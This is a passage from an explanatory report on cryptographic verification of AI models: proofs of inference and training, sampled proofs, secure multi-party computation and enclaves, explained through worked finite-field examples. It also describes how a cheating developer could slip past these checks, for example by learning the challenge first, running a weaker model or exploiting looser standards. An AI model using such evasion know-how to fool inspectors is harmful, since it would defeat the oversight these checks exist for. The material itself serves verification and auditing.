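- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
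- Zero knowledge: the inspector learns that the statement is true, and nothing more about the weights or the numbers calculated from them.

The proof should also be short and quick to check, or the inspector would need as much computing power as the developer.

### Checking one matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications. A layer takes a table of numbers X, multiplies it by its table of weights W, and passes on the result:

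Y = W · X

An inspector could verify Y by repeating the multiplication, but that takes as much work as the original. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut. The inspector picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether

W · (X · r) = Y · r

Because the test multiplies tables only by single columns, it takes about 3n² multiplications for tables with n rows and n columns, instead of n³. That is about 5,500 times fewer when n is 16,384.

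Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field. In the field of size 101, for example, the only numbers are 0 to 100, and after each operation one keeps the remainder from dividing by 101. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and X has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct Y has the rows (17, 20) and (43, 50), but the developer claims 51 instead of 50. The inspector picks r = (3, 5) and calculates

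X · r = (45, 61)

W · (X · r) = (151, 379), which is (50, 76) in the field

claimed Y · r = (151, 384), which is (50, 81) in the field

The last entries differ, so the claim is false. The check would have missed this error only if the second number in r had been 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening. In a field of size p, the check misses any wrong answer with probability at most 1/p, and practical systems use fields with billions of elements or more.

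The developer must commit to Y before it learns r. If it knew that r was (3, 5), it could replace the second row of Y with (48, 47). Both numbers are wrong, but 48 × 3 + 47 × 5 is 379, the same total that the correct row gives.

Freivalds' check hides nothing by itself. To calculate the left side, the inspector needs W, which the developer wants to keep secret.

### Hiding the weights

To do without W, the inspector needs a commitment that the developer can open at a single point, plus a way to reduce the whole calculation to that point. Take the first row of W, the weights 2 and 1. The developer claims that 2 × 45 + 1 × 61 equals 50 in the field. Both sides draw straight lines through the numbers:

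w(t) = 2 − t, which gives the weights at t = 0 and t = 1

x(t) = 45 + 16t, which gives 45 and 61 at the same points

Their product is g(t) = 90 − 13t − 16t², and the claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 50. The two sides then proceed as follows:

1. The developer sends the three coefficients of g. The inspector confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 90 + 61 = 151, which is 50 in the field.
2. The inspector picks a random t, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 77.
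3. The developer opens its commitment at t = 10 and reveals w(10) = −8, or 93 in the field. The inspector calculates x(10) = 3 and confirms that 93 × 3 is 77 in the field.

A developer that claimed a wrong sum would have to send a wrong g. Two different quadratic curves agree at no more than two values of t, so the false claim would go undetected at most 2 times in 101. A row of 16,384 weights needs 14 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. At the end, the developer still opens only one number, a mixture of all the weights in the row. This procedure is called the sumcheck protocol, and zkLLMPoT and many other systems build on it.

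The commitment also has to stop the developer from lying about w(10). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which the developer extends the weights with an error-correcting code and then puts the result in a Merkle tree. The code spreads any change over a large share of the entries, so a modest number of random openings exposes a false value.

In a real model, X is usually secret too, because it is the output of an earlier layer. The inspector therefore treats x(10) as a new claim about that layer and works backward to the prompt. The inspector doesn't have to be present, because the developer can derive each random challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. This produces a proof that anyone can check later.

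The procedure so far leaks information about the weights. The value w(10) = −8 gives the inspector one equation for two unknown weights, and an opening at another point would reveal both. A zero-knowledge version mixes committed random numbers into everything the developer sends, in a way that cancels out in the checks. Sable leaves this step out. Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and intends the system for open models.

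### Turning a language model into integers

Finite fields contain only whole numbers, but models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which different machines round differently. The developer therefore has to prove the results of an integer version of the model. For steps that aren't simple sums and products, such as turning scores into probabilities, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of precomputed values.

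151 and 50 are the same number in the field of size 101 because they leave the same remainder, so a developer could use one in place of the other and still satisfy the equation. Sable prevents this by proving limits on the size of every number, so that none can wrap around.

The integer version also behaves differently from the original. When Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Conversion lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models on two common benchmarks by at most 1.7 percentage points, a drop that would matter only for a model close to a score limit.

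A limit on perplexity is more sensitive. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, which adds about 0.08 to the loss. Pachocki's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by the same amount, although they were measured on a different text. A model that is too capable could therefore pass because its integer version performs worse. The two sides would have to set the limit for the integer version, or require the developer to serve that version to customers.

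### Proving a model's answers

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed attaching such proofs to benchmark results so that users could verify a developer's scores instead of trusting them. The main obstacle was the amount of computation required. In the same year, the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove a single inference for a model with 13 billion parameters.

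In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on a quantized version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. It also reports that one previous system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick's output, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster.

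Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the developer needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for each 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and the inspector can check it in 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

An overhead of 70 to 95 times is far too much for every customer request, but an inspection covers only 500 questions. If each question filled a 1,024-token window, proving Maverick's answers would take about 78 minutes on one H100. The model in the running example uses all of its trillion parameters for every token. If proving time grows in proportion to the parameters used per token, the proof would take about three days on one GPU, or a few hours on 20. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise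 concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, while sampling suits a constant stream of requests and enclaves suit parties willing to trust the hardware.

The short window is a bigger problem than the cost. Recent models may reason for thousands of tokens before they answer a hard question. A test that cuts them off at 1,024 tokens would understate their ability, so a score under the limit would prove little. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, and proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for about six cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. However, Sable's proofs don't hide the weights.

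Solberg also compares what the two systems check. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the most likely one after the given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with one letter. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard, and it can't detect that somebody cut the answer short. FlashProve also doesn't check the random selection of tokens when a model generates text. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random selection and the point where the model stops.

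FlashProve could also help show that the tested model is the one customers use. If the developer commits to one set of weights, the inspector can demand proofs for its own test and for a random sample of customers' answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 10% to the GPU time. But the top token of FlashProve's integer model differs from that of the 16-bit model at 7% to 9% of positions, so a 300-token answer from the 16-bit model would contain 20 or more tokens that fail the strict check. The inspector would have to accept the looser standard, which gives a developer some room to cheat.

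The inspector still has to trust the software that checks the proof. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and also used Lean to write a slow reference verifier. The faster verifier agreed with the reference on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. A rival state could make that comparison at home or write its own verifier, which is much easier than examining a foreign chip.

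### Checking only part of the calculation

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds by checking only part of the calculation. The developer puts every intermediate number of the calculation into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The inspector picks a number in the output at random and recalculates it from the weights and its inputs. The inspector then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the test, layer by layer, until reaching the prompt.

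Testing a full path, which connects the answer to the known prompt, works better than testing isolated numbers, because the traces of two models often differ only in the later layers. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method detected every substituted model that behaved very differently from the original. It also withstood several attempts to forge the intermediate numbers.

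These results don't prove soundness against every cheat, because the formal argument covers a developer that runs a substantially different model but not one that alters a few answers to get just under a limit. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, since the developer reveals real weights and intermediate numbers. In a simple network with 100 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, opening one path would reveal about 1.6 million weights.

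Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for resolving disagreements between two computers when at least one is honest. The inspector repeatedly halves the disputed calculation to find the first step where they differ, then checks only that step. This takes roughly 40 rounds for a model with a trillion parameters. Cankaya's auditing room could use a similar search to find why its computers disagree, if their calculations are exactly reproducible.

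*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider serves its model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and later proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct within rounding error. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Reducing the share it could skip to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The default is meant to catch a provider that saves money by switching to a cheaper model, but a compliance inspector would need a stricter setting.

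### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training could settle the claim about the banned virus protocols more firmly than any of the sampling methods. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system called ZKAudit, which works in two stages:

1. The developer publishes hashes of the training data and the finished weights. It proves that training a model with a known architecture on this data produced these weights.
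2. The inspector sends a function of the data and weights, such as a count of documents that match a banned list. The developer proves the result, and the inspector learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

The memorization test for training transcripts would probably miss half a billion tokens of protocols among 15 trillion, but an exact proof would not, because even one extra document would change the weights. However, ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't detect harmful content that somebody has planted in the data, so the inspector's function has to recognise the protocols.

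Training is much harder to prove than inference because every step adds a backward pass and a weight update, and each step depends on the one before. Early practical systems could handle little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits Kaizen, a 2024 system, with a better way to combine proofs across many steps. But Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years.

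Faster proofs alone would not solve this for the largest models. Training the model in the running example would take 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier about 26 days. If proving the training took 80 times as much computation, similar to FlashProve's overhead for inference, the same chips would need almost six years. Fine-tuning is a more realistic target. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that tie a fine-tuned model to the origin of its data and an agreed policy. With the same 80-fold overhead, proving the 2,100 chip-hours of fine-tuning on the virus protocols would take 1,000 chips about a week. A developer that did this fine-tuning in secret would not offer a proof of it.

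*ZKPROV* (2025) avoids proving the training steps. It uses signed information about a dataset to link a model to data that an authority has approved. An inspector looking for banned data also needs a guarantee that the model trained on nothing else, which is hard to give without following the training steps.

Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the inspector then chooses the test text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took at most 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. The method works well for checking a perplexity limit but can't show which data the developer used. At *AViD Workshop 2026*, research groups also discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computing power used in training.

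### Keeping the questions secret as well

In all these systems, the developer runs the model and therefore sees the inspector's questions. The inspector has to write a new test for each inspection and can't use questions that would be dangerous to reveal.

Secure multi-party computation protects both sides' secrets without an enclave. Each party splits its numbers into random-looking shares. Working modulo 101, the developer can split a weight of 7 into 60 and 48, keep 60 and send 48 to the inspector. The shares add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101, but neither share alone reveals the weight. The inspector splits its questions in the same way. Both parties then calculate on their shares and combine the results only at the end. The developer never sees the questions, the inspector never sees the weights, and they can agree to reveal only the verdict.

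Adding two secret-shared numbers is easy, but multiplying them requires messages or random numbers prepared in advance, and steps that aren't sums or products take many more messages. The inspector would also need its own large computer, since its share of the weights is as big as the full set. Many fast protocols assume that both parties follow the rules. Protecting against a party that cheats takes more computation and communication, and the parties also have to confirm that the developer entered the weights it committed to.

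*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes using privacy-protecting methods to also check a provider's answers. The aim is to reduce computation, since the paper describes the best zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, though that comparison predates FlashProve.

Homomorphic encryption would let the inspector encrypt its questions and have the developer run the model on them without decrypting them. Only the inspector could read the questions and answers, and the weights would never leave the developer's machines. But the method is far slower than ordinary inference, because the encrypted numbers are much larger than the originals and the developer has to refresh them regularly before errors build up. It also doesn't provide soundness by itself. The developer could run a weaker model on the encrypted questions,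 so it would have to add a proof that it used the committed one.

### Proofs and enclaves compared

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Sampled proof | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what needs trust | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access | Cryptography and the verifying software | The same, plus evidence that other models can't imitate the calculation | Cryptography; in fast versions, that the parties follow the rules |
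| Cost | 1% to 3% on Nvidia's B200 with tuned software | 70 to 95 times the GPU time (FlashProve) | Milliseconds for each proof | A large computer on each side and heavy traffic between them |
| Size of model | Protected memory is the limit; the largest models need several machines | 400 billion parameters on one GPU | Tested on 7 billion parameters | Each side needs room for a share as big as the weights |
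| Can the test stay secret? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What the output leaks | The agreed result, and whatever escapes through side channels | The proved statement, often including the architecture | Some weights and intermediate numbers | The agreed result, often along with the architecture |

FlashProve can handle a 400-billion-parameter model on one 80-gigabyte GPU because it keeps the weights in ordinary memory and processes them one segment at a time. It needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The developer's hardware needs no special security features, so a proof could come from old chips or chips made by a rival state.

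An enclave is still the better choice for an auditor with a secret test. A rival state that doesn't trust the enclave could use a proof with fresh, harmless questions. The two sides could also combine the methods by running the secret test in an enclave and using proofs to show that customers' answers come from the same weights. They would then need evidence that the enclave's hash and the proof system's commitment were computed from the same file.

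### Undeclared work and revealing results

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Constantin gives the example of regulators checking that a provider's chips are serving approved models. A proof can confirm this only for the answers it accompanies. As Song explains, it shows that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation but does not show which GPU did the work, so the inspector still needs a separate way to detect undeclared work.

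Zero knowledge also doesn't hide what the proved statement itself reveals. Rivals can still learn how good the model is from a proof of its exact loss. Liang and colleagues mention that their system can also prove the loss on a single text, which would make membership inference easier. The developer therefore needs a rule for which statements it will prove and how often.

If a developer serves an ordinary floating-point model but proves its answers with an integer version, some proofs will fail because the two versions disagree. Song points out that these failures depend on numbers inside the model, so an observer who sends enough requests can learn about the model from the missing proofs. In an inspection, the developer can avoid this by using the integer version from the start. A missing proof should then count as a failed check, just like a missing result from an enclave.
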